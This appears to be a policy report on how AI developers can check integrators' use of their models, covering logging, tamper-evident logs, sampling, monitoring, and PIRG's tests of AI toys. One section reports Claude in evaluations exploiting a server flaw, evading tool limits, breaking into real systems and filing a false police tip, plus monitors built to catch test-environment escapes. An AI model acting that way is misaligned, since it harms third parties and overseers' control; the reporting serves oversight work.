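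Proofs are most useful to people who don't have the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a model to save money. The router's customers could check the proofs themselves. A developer with the weights and the records can usually replay an answer with much less computation than a proof requires. Without the records, the developer can't check a proof either, but a customer could check one and report the result.

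### Changes outside the model call

Neither replay nor proofs check whether the information in the prompt is accurate. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge systems prove only the model's own computation, so the company running an agent could still invent the results of tool calls. Suppose the boiler chatbot looks up free appointments, and the software firm's code falsely reports that only the expensive emergency service is available. The model would pass this on to the customer. A replay would still match and a proof would still be valid, because the false result was part of the prompt.

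Replay also fails to detect when the interface cuts off a gas warning, because the host's record still contains the full answer. Even if the developer replayed the shortened text from the customer's screen, all the remaining tokens would match, and only the missing end-of-answer marker would reveal the cut. FlashProve would accept the shortened text as a shorter answer. Sable would reject it, but only if somebody checked the proof against the text on the customer's screen instead of the host's record.

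## Usage logs and monitoring

Replaying an exchange requires a record of it, and so does investigating a complaint. If a customer reports in March that the boiler chatbot gave dangerous advice in January, a log might show what the model received at the time, provided somebody recorded the right details and kept them. Testing the current system won't recover that information.

### What a useful record contains

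The table lists the main fields. The last column gives the source of each field when the software firm calls the developer's own API.

| Field | What the developer can do with it | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Match an answer to a complaint or a known fault | Developer |
| Account | Identify the integrator | Developer |
| Model version, settings and seed | Check the configuration and replay the answer | Developer |
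| System prompt, or its hash | Notice that the gas instruction has changed | Developer, from the request |
| Tool calls and their results | Follow what the model proposed and what came back | Developer for the calls, integrator for the results |
| Classifier verdicts | Look for answers that no classifier checked | Each company, for its own classifiers |
| End-user identifier | Separate one abusive customer from thousands of ordinary ones | Integrator |

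If a required filter should record a verdict on every answer, a missing verdict can be especially useful because a program can search the whole log for answers without one. But the software firm's code could write "passed" without running the filter, so the developer would still need evidence such as a proof-of-guardrail report to rely on that field. When a cloud platform hosts the model, the platform supplies most of the fields that the developer would otherwise record.

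### What developers keep and for how long

Retention terms determine how far back a developer can look. The table gives the default terms for prompts and answers as of late 2026, except Google's, which are from 2025.

| Service | Default retention | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's API, most models | None, with exceptions for some features and flagged content | Anthropic, where it keeps anything |
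| Anthropic's API, most capable models | At least 30 days | Anthropic |
| The same Anthropic models on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform | At least 30 days | The cloud provider |
| Google's Gemini API (2025) | 55 days for abuse monitoring | Google |

OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs can include prompts, answers and classifier outputs. OpenAI may keep them for more than 30 days if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs under zero data retention (ZDR), but they then become responsible for making sure that their users follow OpenAI's policies, so OpenAI again has to rely on the integrator.

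OpenAI can withdraw this option for particular customers and models. Under one of the replacement arrangements, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

Anthropic's retention terms now depend on the model. *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' retention for six models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, because some misuse is detectable only across many requests. For other models, Anthropic has shortened retention. In 2025, it deleted API prompts and answers within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?* It no longer keeps conversations with these other models by default, though it may keep flagged ones for up to two years, according to *API and data retention*.

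Anthropic could review the past month of conversations from a boiler chatbot built on Fable 5.2. If the software firm that built the chatbot had chosen a cheaper model, Anthropic would probably have the text of a conversation only if its systems had flagged it. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

Developers' access to data from cloud platforms is also changing. In 2025, Amazon told Bedrock customers that model developers couldn't read their prompts. By June 2026, it required customers who wanted certain models, including Fable 5, to choose a setting that lets Amazon retain data and share it with the model's developer. Anthropic's current documentation says the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment, so Anthropic may not have routine access even when customers permit sharing. Google Cloud now offers two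 versions of Claude, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google, and the customer's choice determines which company processes the prompts.

### Making later edits detectable

An integrator that keeps the log could edit an embarrassing record before the developer asks for it. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. Public logs of website certificates already work this way.

The simplest version is a hash chain. The software firm hashes the first record, then hashes each later record together with the previous hash. Changing a record therefore changes its hash and every hash after it, so if the firm sends the developer the latest hash every night, the developer can detect later changes to the records it covers. To check a record against the latest hash, though, the developer has to recompute every hash from that record onward.

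A Merkle tree makes it easier to check a single record. Suppose the log has eight records. The firm hashes each one, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs to get four, then two, then one. This last hash, called the root, depends on every record.

The developer can then ask for two kinds of proof.

- An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. For record 3, the firm supplies the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The developer hashes record 3, combines the result with these three in order, and checks that it gets the root. For a log of a million records, the proof takes about 20 hashes, and the developer doesn't see any other customer's conversation.
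- A consistency proof shows that the firm has only added records since the last check. Suppose the log had four records yesterday and has eight today. The developer already has yesterday's root, which covers records 1 to 4. The firm supplies the combined hash of records 5 to 8. If the two together produce today's root, the first four records haven't changed.

The firm could still keep two logs, one for the developer and one for a regulator, and produce valid proofs for both. This is harder if the firm sends each new root to several independent organisations that act as witnesses. Each witness checks that the new log extends the one it last approved, then signs the root. If the developer and the regulator accept only roots signed by most of the witnesses, the firm can't maintain two versions unless a witness is dishonest. The witnesses receive only hashes, so they don't learn what customers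 wrote.

With this design, the firm can erase a conversation after 30 days and keep its hash, and proofs for the other records will still work. Someone might be able to guess a short record from its hash, so the firm should add a random number to the record before hashing it, as with a system prompt.

A tamper-evident log can't show that the firm left out a conversation or entered a false record from the start. With nightly roots, the firm can also change each day's records until that night. Comparing the log with the bill can expose some omissions. If the developer charged the firm for 9,000 calls and the log has 8,200, the firm has to explain the other 800. This works only for calls counted by a meter that the developer runs or trusts.

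### How many records to check

A program can search every record for a missing verdict, but replaying answers or having people read them costs more, so a developer would check only a sample. If a share *p* of the logged calls skipped a safeguard and the developer checks *n* random calls, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 0.1 percent of calls skipped the boiler chatbot's output filter. If the developer samples 3,000 calls at random, the chance that the filter checked all of them is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. The developer therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one call that skipped the filter.

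| Share of calls that skipped the safeguard | Calls to check for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | About 300 |
| 0.1 percent | About 3,000 |
| 0.01 percent | About 30,000 |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the log. Checking 3,000 calls works about as well for a service with 100 million calls as for one with 100,000. But it gives only a rough estimate of how common the problem is. If one call in 3,000 was skipped, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.2 percent.

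The calculation assumes that the skipped calls are in the log and that the developer recognises them. If the firm had left out half of them, the chance of finding one would fall to about 78 percent, and to zero if it had left out all of them. As with sampled proofs, the firm also has to commit to the log before it learns which records the developer will check.

### Monitoring without reading every conversation

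Developers have a reason to store conversations as well as check each one in real time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Use of a stolen customer key can also be hard to detect without a record of that customer's normal traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI have both designed systems in which software examines the stored text so that the developer's staff don't have to.

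OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing in August. Customers' text stays on their own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys they control. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use this to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share the text if it wants to appeal.

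Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends flags to the customer's staff to investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026, including for customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In the meantime, some customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for their own internal applications.

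These systems are better at catching an outsider who misuses a customer's account than at catching the customer itself. The bank should get the alert if a thief has stolen its key, but an alert that goes only to the software firm won't help Anthropic if that firm has broken Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's design is more useful because even a category and a severity would give OpenAI grounds to ask questions. Anthropic couldn't even read the risk scores from its monitor on Claude Gov.

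Neither company describes using its system to check an integrator's wrapper, but either system could probably do so. Software running on the stored data could compare each system prompt with the integrator's commitment and report to the developer only whether they matched.

Anthropic has also summarised traffic in bulk with Clio, a system it described in 2024. Claude summarises conversations, leaving out identifying details, and Clio groups similar ones. Analysts see descriptions of groups above a minimum size. In one case, Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules. Anthropic later used similar methods to study how businesses use its API.

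For the boiler chatbot, a summary could show that many conversations on the account were about writing computer code, which would suggest that someone else was using the account. It probably wouldn't show that one customer had learned how to bypass a flame sensor, because a group that small wouldn't appear.

### Identifying the end customer

If thousands of boiler owners share one account, the developer can't easily tell whether 50 suspicious requests came from one person or from 50. It needs the integrator to label each request by user.

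Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a test feature that lets an integrator create a profile for a person who uses its product, or for a company it resells Claude to, and attach the profile's ID to each request. The profile can include an account status, a country and a hash of an email address. OpenAI's API accepts a similar label, called a safety identifier, and OpenAI recommends hashing a username or email address to create it.

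A label like this lets the developer act against one abuser without cutting off everyone else on the account, so an honest integrator has a good reason to supply it. But Anthropic says it doesn't verify the details in a profile. A dishonest integrator could give all its customers the same ID or invent a new one for every request. Hashing customers' email addresses gives them only limited privacy, because the addresses are fairly easy to guess.

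Anthropic's feature can also generate a link inviting the end customer to enrol in a program. If the customer does, Anthropic might get information that doesn't come from the integrator, though the integrator still has to pass on the link.

### Detecting undisclosed resale

A reseller that hides its business won't identify its customers to the developer, so the developer has to look for signs of reselling in the traffic. Dozens of accounts that share a payment method and send similar prompts at coordinated times probably belong to one operator. An account that claims to be a small shop but sends requests around the clock, on a very wide range of subjects and in many languages, is also worth investigating.

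In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It reported that they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, such companies buy access from proxy services that resell it. One proxy network, it said, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced accounts as they were banned, and mixed the training requests with ordinary customers' traffic to make them harder to spot.

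These figures show that a developer can find resale on a large scale, but not how much it misses. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* doesn't show this either. It counts 11.4 million accounts banned from January to June 2026, but for violations of every kind.

Small resellers are probably harder to catch, especially if they use a legitimate business's account. If someone sold access through the boiler maker's chatbot, the account and payment method would both be genuine. The developer might notice people asking a boiler chatbot to write essays, but only if it kept and examined the text, or at least a summary of it.

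### Objections from integrators and users

A software firm may object that logs would reveal its trade secrets, since its system prompt and its choice of documents are much of what it sells. This objection is fairly weak on the developer's own API, because the developer already receives both to run the model, and logging changes how long it keeps them. The objection is stronger when the firm or another company hosts the model and the developer would otherwise receive nothing. The firm could then give the developer cryptographic commitments to its prompts instead of the text.

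Users' privacy is harder to protect. Someone with a broken boiler might give their address and mention that an elderly parent is at home with no heating, without knowing that another company supplies the chatbot's model. Businesses told Anthropic that letting another company hold their data meant notifying their customers and changing contracts. Some also have to follow strict rules about who can read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. Customer-held storage and automated review address much of this, but somebody still holds sensitive conversations that could leak.

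A developer can reduce the risk by collecting only what a particular check needs. It can monitor the model version, system prompt and classifier results without keeping any conversations. It needs the conversation text to judge whether the advice was safe, but a small sample, deleted after review, may be enough.

Some integrators also compete with the developer. Cognition and Factory, which have endorsed Anthropic's new safeguards, sell AI coding agents that compete with Anthropic's Claude Code. Their logs could show Anthropic which features programmers use most and which instructions make an agent work well. Anthropic promises not to train on business customers' data without permission, but that promise alone wouldn't stop a product team from studying the data.

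Keeping the logs encrypted with the integrator's own keys is a better answer, as long as the developer's software sends back only safety alerts. An independent auditor could also hold the logs and report only breaches. Neither arrangement would hide how much a competitor uses the model, because the developer needs that figure for billing.

### A false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

A developer with full access to its logs can still take months to notice a problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways the company hadn't intended. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on paid data, used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool, and submitted a sensitive form.

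Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form. It claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

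Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in early October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They also had a record of the tip, but their website had marked it as spam and they found it only after Anthropic contacted them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

This case involved no integrator. Anthropic had trained the model, set up the test and kept the logs. It had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A monitor that looked for breaches of those instructions could easily have missed the tip.

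Anthropic had already missed a more serious incident in its logs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search left out some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic noticed these transcripts only in August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group.

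Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The fourth incident had been in Anthropic's records for months, but no sample drawn from the first set could have found it.

These delays make a 30-day retention period look short. If an integrator's agent had sent the same tip through Anthropic's API, Anthropic could not have found the text 72 days later unless a classifier had flagged it or the integrator had kept a copy. Longer retention would help with such investigations but would reduce users' privacy. A reasonable compromise might be to keep a few fields for longer, such as the time, the account and the web address a tool contacted.

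Faster detection would reduce the need for old records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic also built tools that blocked all of them in testing, and it suspended live internet access for internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable.

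A developer could similarly protect an integrator's agent on its own API by withholding any response that contains a dangerous tool call.

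## Testing finished products and enforcing the terms

Anyone who buys a finished product can see what its customers get, including parts that logs and replays don't cover. The best-documented tests of this kind come from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group that has reported on dangerous toys for 40 years. In 2025 it began testing toys that use a large language model to talk with children.

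### The Kumma bear

PIRG's researchers bought four such toys (Murray, Cross and colleagues, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, 2025). One could not keep an internet connection. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. They asked some questions early in a conversation and others during chats lasting ten minutes to an hour.

| Toy | Ages it is sold for | Dangerous objects it helped to find | Long conversations on mature topics |
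|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok | 3 to 12 | Plastic bags | Kept to clear limits |
| Miko 3 | 5 to 10 | Plastic bags and matches | Remembered too little to hold one |
| FoloToy's Kumma | None given | Knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Gave explicit sexual advice |

Kumma, a $99 teddy bear, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model. In short chats it tended to give a little information and then change the subject. In longer ones it discussed sexual practices in detail and raised explicit ideas that the researchers had not mentioned, so a test made up only of short chats would have missed the worst behaviour. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask the questions the researchers asked.

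Kumma gave its notorious step-by-step guide to lighting a match after the researchers had switched it to a model from Mistral, a French developer. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* lists fire-lighting instructions among the bear's failures but names only OpenAI as its supplier. The mistake is easy to make because a product test can show a bad answer without showing whose model produced it.

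PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. The next day, PIRG announced that OpenAI said it had "suspended this developer for violating our policies", according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear, Kumma. Harding's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025) reports that Kumma was back on sale by 12 December, and that PIRG found it no longer explained sexual kinks or how to light matches. PIRG tested seven toys the following year. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats.

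Alilo, a Chinese company, advertised its Smart AI Bunny as using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. After the bunny discussed sexual topics in PIRG's 2025 tests, Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review". In 2026 the bunny again gave explicit answers, and it told researchers where to find bleach and knives. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. OpenAI was investigating but had not yet identified an account to suspend.

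Two toys provide little evidence, and bad publicity may have influenced FoloToy more than losing its account did. Still, a developer needs to identify a customer before it can suspend that customer's account.

### What OpenAI says it checks

OpenAI makes the toy company responsible for protecting children. Its usage policies require companies that build on its models to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to sexual, violent or self-harm content unsuitable for their age. OpenAI told Harding that companies aiming products at children must also follow the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and obtain parents' consent.

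OpenAI says it runs classifiers to help stop people from using its services to harm minors, and that it acts against companies that break its rules. It also offers companies tools for detecting harmful content. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether toy companies have to use these tools or whether any do.

If Kumma's default model was the one FoloToy stated, the toy's conversations passed through OpenAI's systems. Yet OpenAI announced no action until after PIRG had done its tests. The classifiers may have missed the conversations or flagged them without anyone following up, but OpenAI didn't say which in its statements.

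Kumma's answers were also hard for the classifiers to judge, because much of what it said might be acceptable between adults. Whether an answer broke the rules depended on who was listening, which may not be clear from the text of a single answer. The system prompt is probably a better clue. If FoloToy instructed the model to act as a child's teddy bear, OpenAI received that instruction with every request. A developer could search for such prompts and apply stricter checks to those accounts.

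### Getting developer access

In March 2026 PIRG published a second report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, on how AI companies vet the businesses that build on their models. Its researchers signed up for developer access as an ordinary customer would. According to Landymore, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors.

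The researchers then built a simulated teddy bear chatbot on three platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. The platforms were Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News article. So Anthropic's question did not stop the researchers from building the bear. According to the same article, people who signed up as an "individual" instead of an "organization" never saw Anthropic's extra terms for products used by minors.

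PIRG also found more than 20 toys advertised as using OpenAI's models and five advertised as using Google's, although Google forbids using its models in services aimed at under-18s. Some sellers misspelled the models' names or named both companies, so these counts are a better measure of advertising than of actual use.

R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both reports, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who says they are making a product for children. The list would take little effort to compile, and the developer could use it to choose which products to buy and test. A dishonest company could lie to stay off the list, but a false declaration would give the developer a simple reason to close its account.

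### Was GPT-5.1 in the bear?

When PIRG prepared the March report, FoloToy was still advertising access to GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* had earlier reported that OpenAI was "seemingly" letting FoloToy use its models again. OpenAI's later statement contradicts this, unless OpenAI restored the access and then revoked it again.

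PIRG considered several explanations. FoloToy might have advertised falsely, opened an account under another name, or run one of OpenAI's open-weight models, though the advertising would still have been wrong in that last case because GPT-5.1 is not open-weight. FoloToy could also have bought access through a cloud platform or a shadow API. OpenAI's statement about FoloToy's access could then be accurate even if the bear was using GPT-5.1.

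Recording the bear's internet traffic probably wouldn't show which model it uses, because a toy like this can send speech to its maker's server, which then contacts the model. A fingerprint test would also be difficult, since the bear's instructions shape every answer and the tester has to interact with it through speech.

OpenAI and a tester could settle most of it together. The tester would say an odd sentence to the bear, such as "purple ladders enjoy cold soup", and note the time. OpenAI would then search its recent API traffic for those words. A match would identify the account that sent them. Finding no match would be weaker evidence, because the text might have gone through Microsoft's cloud or an account whose prompts OpenAI doesn't keep.

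FoloToy could provide stronger evidence by giving OpenAI the request identifiers from a few test conversations. OpenAI's API labels each request with an identifier, so OpenAI could look them up. Invoices from FoloToy's supplier would also help. Senator Blackburn's office asked FoloToy in a letter to name, by 25 February 2026, the companies with which it shares data. A complete answer should include whoever supplied the model.

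### Testing as a customer

PIRG's method would work for most consumer products, including the boiler chatbot. A developer, or a testing firm it hires, could follow these steps.

1. Turn the terms into test cases. "Keep minors safe" is too vague to test, but "does not tell a user aged 5 where to find matches" has a clear pass or fail. For the boiler chatbot, one case would be that it tells anyone who smells gas to leave the house.
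2. Get the product through an ordinary shop, website or app. An integrator could prepare a unit that it knows is going to a tester.
3. Use the real interface and the default settings, then try the other settings that customers can choose. Kumma's owner could switch models, so a clean result with one model would not apply to the next.
4. Include long conversations as well as single questions.
5. Record the date, settings, software version and full conversation, so that the integrator can investigate and others can repeat the test.
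6. Test again after updates, and at intervals in case nobody announces an update.

Testing through the real interface matters because some faults don't appear in the model's text. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a violent video game, and began talking about the game to a user whose age was set to 5. The model was responding to the words it received, so a developer who tested it by typing would have found nothing wrong.

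Product tests can also expose false claims about settings. Ropet says that Minor Mode stops its robotic pet from taking new photos. According to Daily Voice, PIRG found that the toy took pictures of a researcher while the mode was on.

Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, warns that a bear bought in November may behave differently by February. The toy maker can rewrite the system prompt, and the host can replace the model, without altering the toy itself. A developer could require integrators to announce such changes.

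Shopping as a customer isn't an option for Claude Gov, where Anthropic's limits on use were purely contractual.

### What a clean result proves

PIRG looked for failures where it expected to find them. One explicit answer can disprove a claim that a toy never gives such answers, but it doesn't show how often children hear them. Similarly, Common Sense Media (2026) found that 27 percent of AI toys' outputs in its tests were unsuitable for children. The figure for ordinary play could be quite different because it depends on what children ask.

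To estimate a failure rate, a tester needs conversations that resemble real use. The arithmetic is then the same as for sampling a log. If a tester holds 300 independent conversations with a product and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations.

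For a product with 2 million conversations a month, a failure rate of 1 percent would mean 20,000 failures. A test of 300 conversations with no failures can't rule out that many, though it doesn't predict that many either, and the true number could be zero.

| Conversations with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would mean in 2 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | 20,000 |
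| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 200 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005 percent | 10 |

A single failure in 300 conversations would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 percent. If the person or program grading the conversations missed half of the failures, finding no failures would still leave rates of up to 2 percent possible.

It is hard to make test conversations independent of one another. If a tester asks 30 questions ten times each, they learn a lot about those 30 questions but much less about other questions customers might ask. At the lengths PIRG used, 300 conversations would also take between 50 and 300 hours, unless a program could conduct them.

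Testing dangerous situations separately makes better use of this time. Suppose one boiler conversation in 1,000 involves a smell of gas. A random sample of 300 conversations would have a 74 percent chance of including none. If the tester instead held 300 varied conversations about smelling gas and found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 percent for those conversations only. With 2 million conversations a month, about 2,000 would involve a smell of gas, so the chatbot could plausibly mishandle up to 20 of them. Other dangers, such as the technicians' manual that explains how to bypass the flame sensor, would each need their own set of tests.

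### Onboarding, audits and suspension

A failed test is useful to developers only if they can get the integrator to fix the problem. Their usage policies set the rules, and their contracts with integrators have to set the consequences for breaking them.

A stricter sign-up process would make the rules easier to enforce. Before granting full access, a developer could confirm a company's legal identity, ask what it is building and for whom, and require a named person to handle safety complaints. For a children's product, it could also ask for a working sample. These checks would make it harder for a suspended company to return with a new email address and payment card. They would also delay small companies, so it would make sense to save the slower checks for riskier products.

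After an integrator signs up, the developer can learn about the wrapper through an audit right, a contract clause that lets the developer or an independent auditor inspect the integrator's records and systems. For the boiler chatbot, a useful clause would cover the system prompt, filter settings, test results, complaints and the list of companies that handle each request. It would also set a deadline for supplying this information and allow unannounced tests of the product. An auditor who could see the live settings might find a disabled filter that covert tests had missed.

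An audit covers only the systems and period that the auditor examines, and the firm could restore the filter before a scheduled visit. The clause also binds only the company that signed it. If a reseller supplies the model to the boiler chatbot's software firm, the developer needs the reseller to include the same right in its contract with the firm. With a shadow API, the developer has no such contract.

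When an integrator uses a developer's own API, suspending access is the quickest penalty, but it can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suspending a boiler-support chatbot, for example, could leave customers without help on a cold night. A developer can instead respond in stages, first setting a deadline for a fix, then restricting the risky feature, and cutting off access only if the integrator doesn't cooperate. Immediate suspension is easier to justify for a toy that gives children sexual advice.

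Shops can act even when the developer can't identify the account. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (toynews-online.biz, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to withdraw two of the toys PIRG had tested. Amazon, eBay and the British government began investigating a chatbot bunny after it gave sexualised answers (Mortimer, *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, 2026). At least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys to under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. Both companies replied, but neither agreed to do so.

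### What certifications test

Integrators often offer a certificate or an auditor's report as evidence that they are careful. The three schemes below are useful to a developer, but none requires the assessor to hold a few hundred conversations with the product and count the unsafe answers.

| Scheme | What the assessment covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A company's controls for security and, if it chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Whether the chatbot's advice is safe |
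| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether an organisation has a working system for managing its AI risks | Whether a particular product behaves well |
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | A list of controls for AI services, assigned to the companies responsible for them | Whether the controls prevent bad answers in use |

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers whether they were suitably designed on a given date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often several months. A Type 2 auditor might check that the software firm approved changes to the boiler chatbot before releasing them. The firm could still pass after approving a change that removed the gas warning. The firm also chooses which systems the report covers, so a developer should check that the chatbot is among them.

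ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, requires an organisation to assess the risks and effects of its AI, assign responsibility for them, monitor results and correct problems. It also covers relations with suppliers and customers. An accredited body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate applies to this management system rather than to individual products, so two products from the same certified company could differ greatly in safety.

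The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025 with 243 control objectives. The matrix is the most useful of the three for finding out who should run a particular filter, because it divides responsibility among cloud providers, model providers, application providers and others. At the first level of the group's assurance programme, a company assesses itself and publishes its answers, so a developer that wants an outside assessment has to ask for a higher level.

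A developer could ask for the evidence behind a certificate, such as the test plan and recent failures. The developer would still need covert tests to find out whether the integrator's good procedures had produced a good product.

### Duties under EU law

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of an AI system built on it. In the boiler example, the developer is the model provider and the software firm is probably the system provider. Since August 2025, the Act has required model providers to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limits. The documentation must include the acceptable use policy and the technical requirements for integration. Providers of free and open-source models are largely exempt, unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

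Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories agree to answer integrators' requests for further information, normally within 14 days. For models with systemic risk, the code also covers monitoring after release and asks developers to make it easy for integrators to report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

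**The Act requires developers to pass information to integrators but imposes no general duty to verify what integrators do with it.** A developer could comply with the documentation rule without testing the boiler chatbot. Developers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce those risks, which may lead them to monitor how others use their models. But systemic risks are large-scale, and a single toy that gives a child bad advice would rarely count as one.

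The integrator's own duties depend on the product. Since August 2026 the software firm has had to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. If its product were high-risk, it would also have to manage risks, keep logs, test the system and report serious incidents to the authorities. A support chatbot that doesn't control the boiler probably isn't high-risk. An AI toy can be high-risk only if toy safety law requires an outside body to assess it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, originally due from August 2026, to as late as August 2028 for products such as toys.

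An integrator that heavily retrains a model can take on the model provider's duties for the changes it makes. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model, which few integrators will reach. Rewriting a system prompt or removing a filter doesn't count toward that threshold, although either could affect safety more than retraining.

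The EU AI Act gives developers no right to inspect integrators, so a developer that wants one has to put it in the contract. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access to a developer's model to evaluate it, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines. The Act also lets integrators complain to the Commission about a developer.

Liability law may give developers a stronger reason to test finished products. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective toy could sue its maker. They might also be able to sue the supplier of a defective component, which could include the model, if the toy maker built it in or agreed to its inclusion. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. These rules don't require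 a developer to verify its integrators, but a developer that had tested the product and kept the results would be better placed to defend itself.

### US law and voluntary commitments

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could bring a case against a toy maker that lied about its safeguards. In September 2025, the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers.

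COPPA covers online services aimed at children under 13, so it applies directly to many integrators. A letter released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) cites PIRG's findings that toys misrepresented how they used children's data and in some cases failed to obtain consent. COPPA also requires operators of these services to take reasonable steps to determine that companies receiving children's data can protect it, and to get written assurances from them. The toy maker must therefore check its model supplier, though it can rely partly on those assurances. The law doesn't require the supplier to check whether the toy gives safe answers.

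California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover integrators that only build products on somebody else's model, and it doesn't require developers to inspect those products. California's companion chatbot law, which took effect the same month, does apply to integrators. Anyone who offers a companion chatbot to the public must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and give minors extra protections. The law excludes ordinary customer service bots like the boiler chatbot.

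Large developers have made voluntary safety commitments to the White House since 2023. These cover the signatories' own conduct, so a toy maker or software firm that did not sign has no duties under them, though a developer can write similar duties into its contracts.

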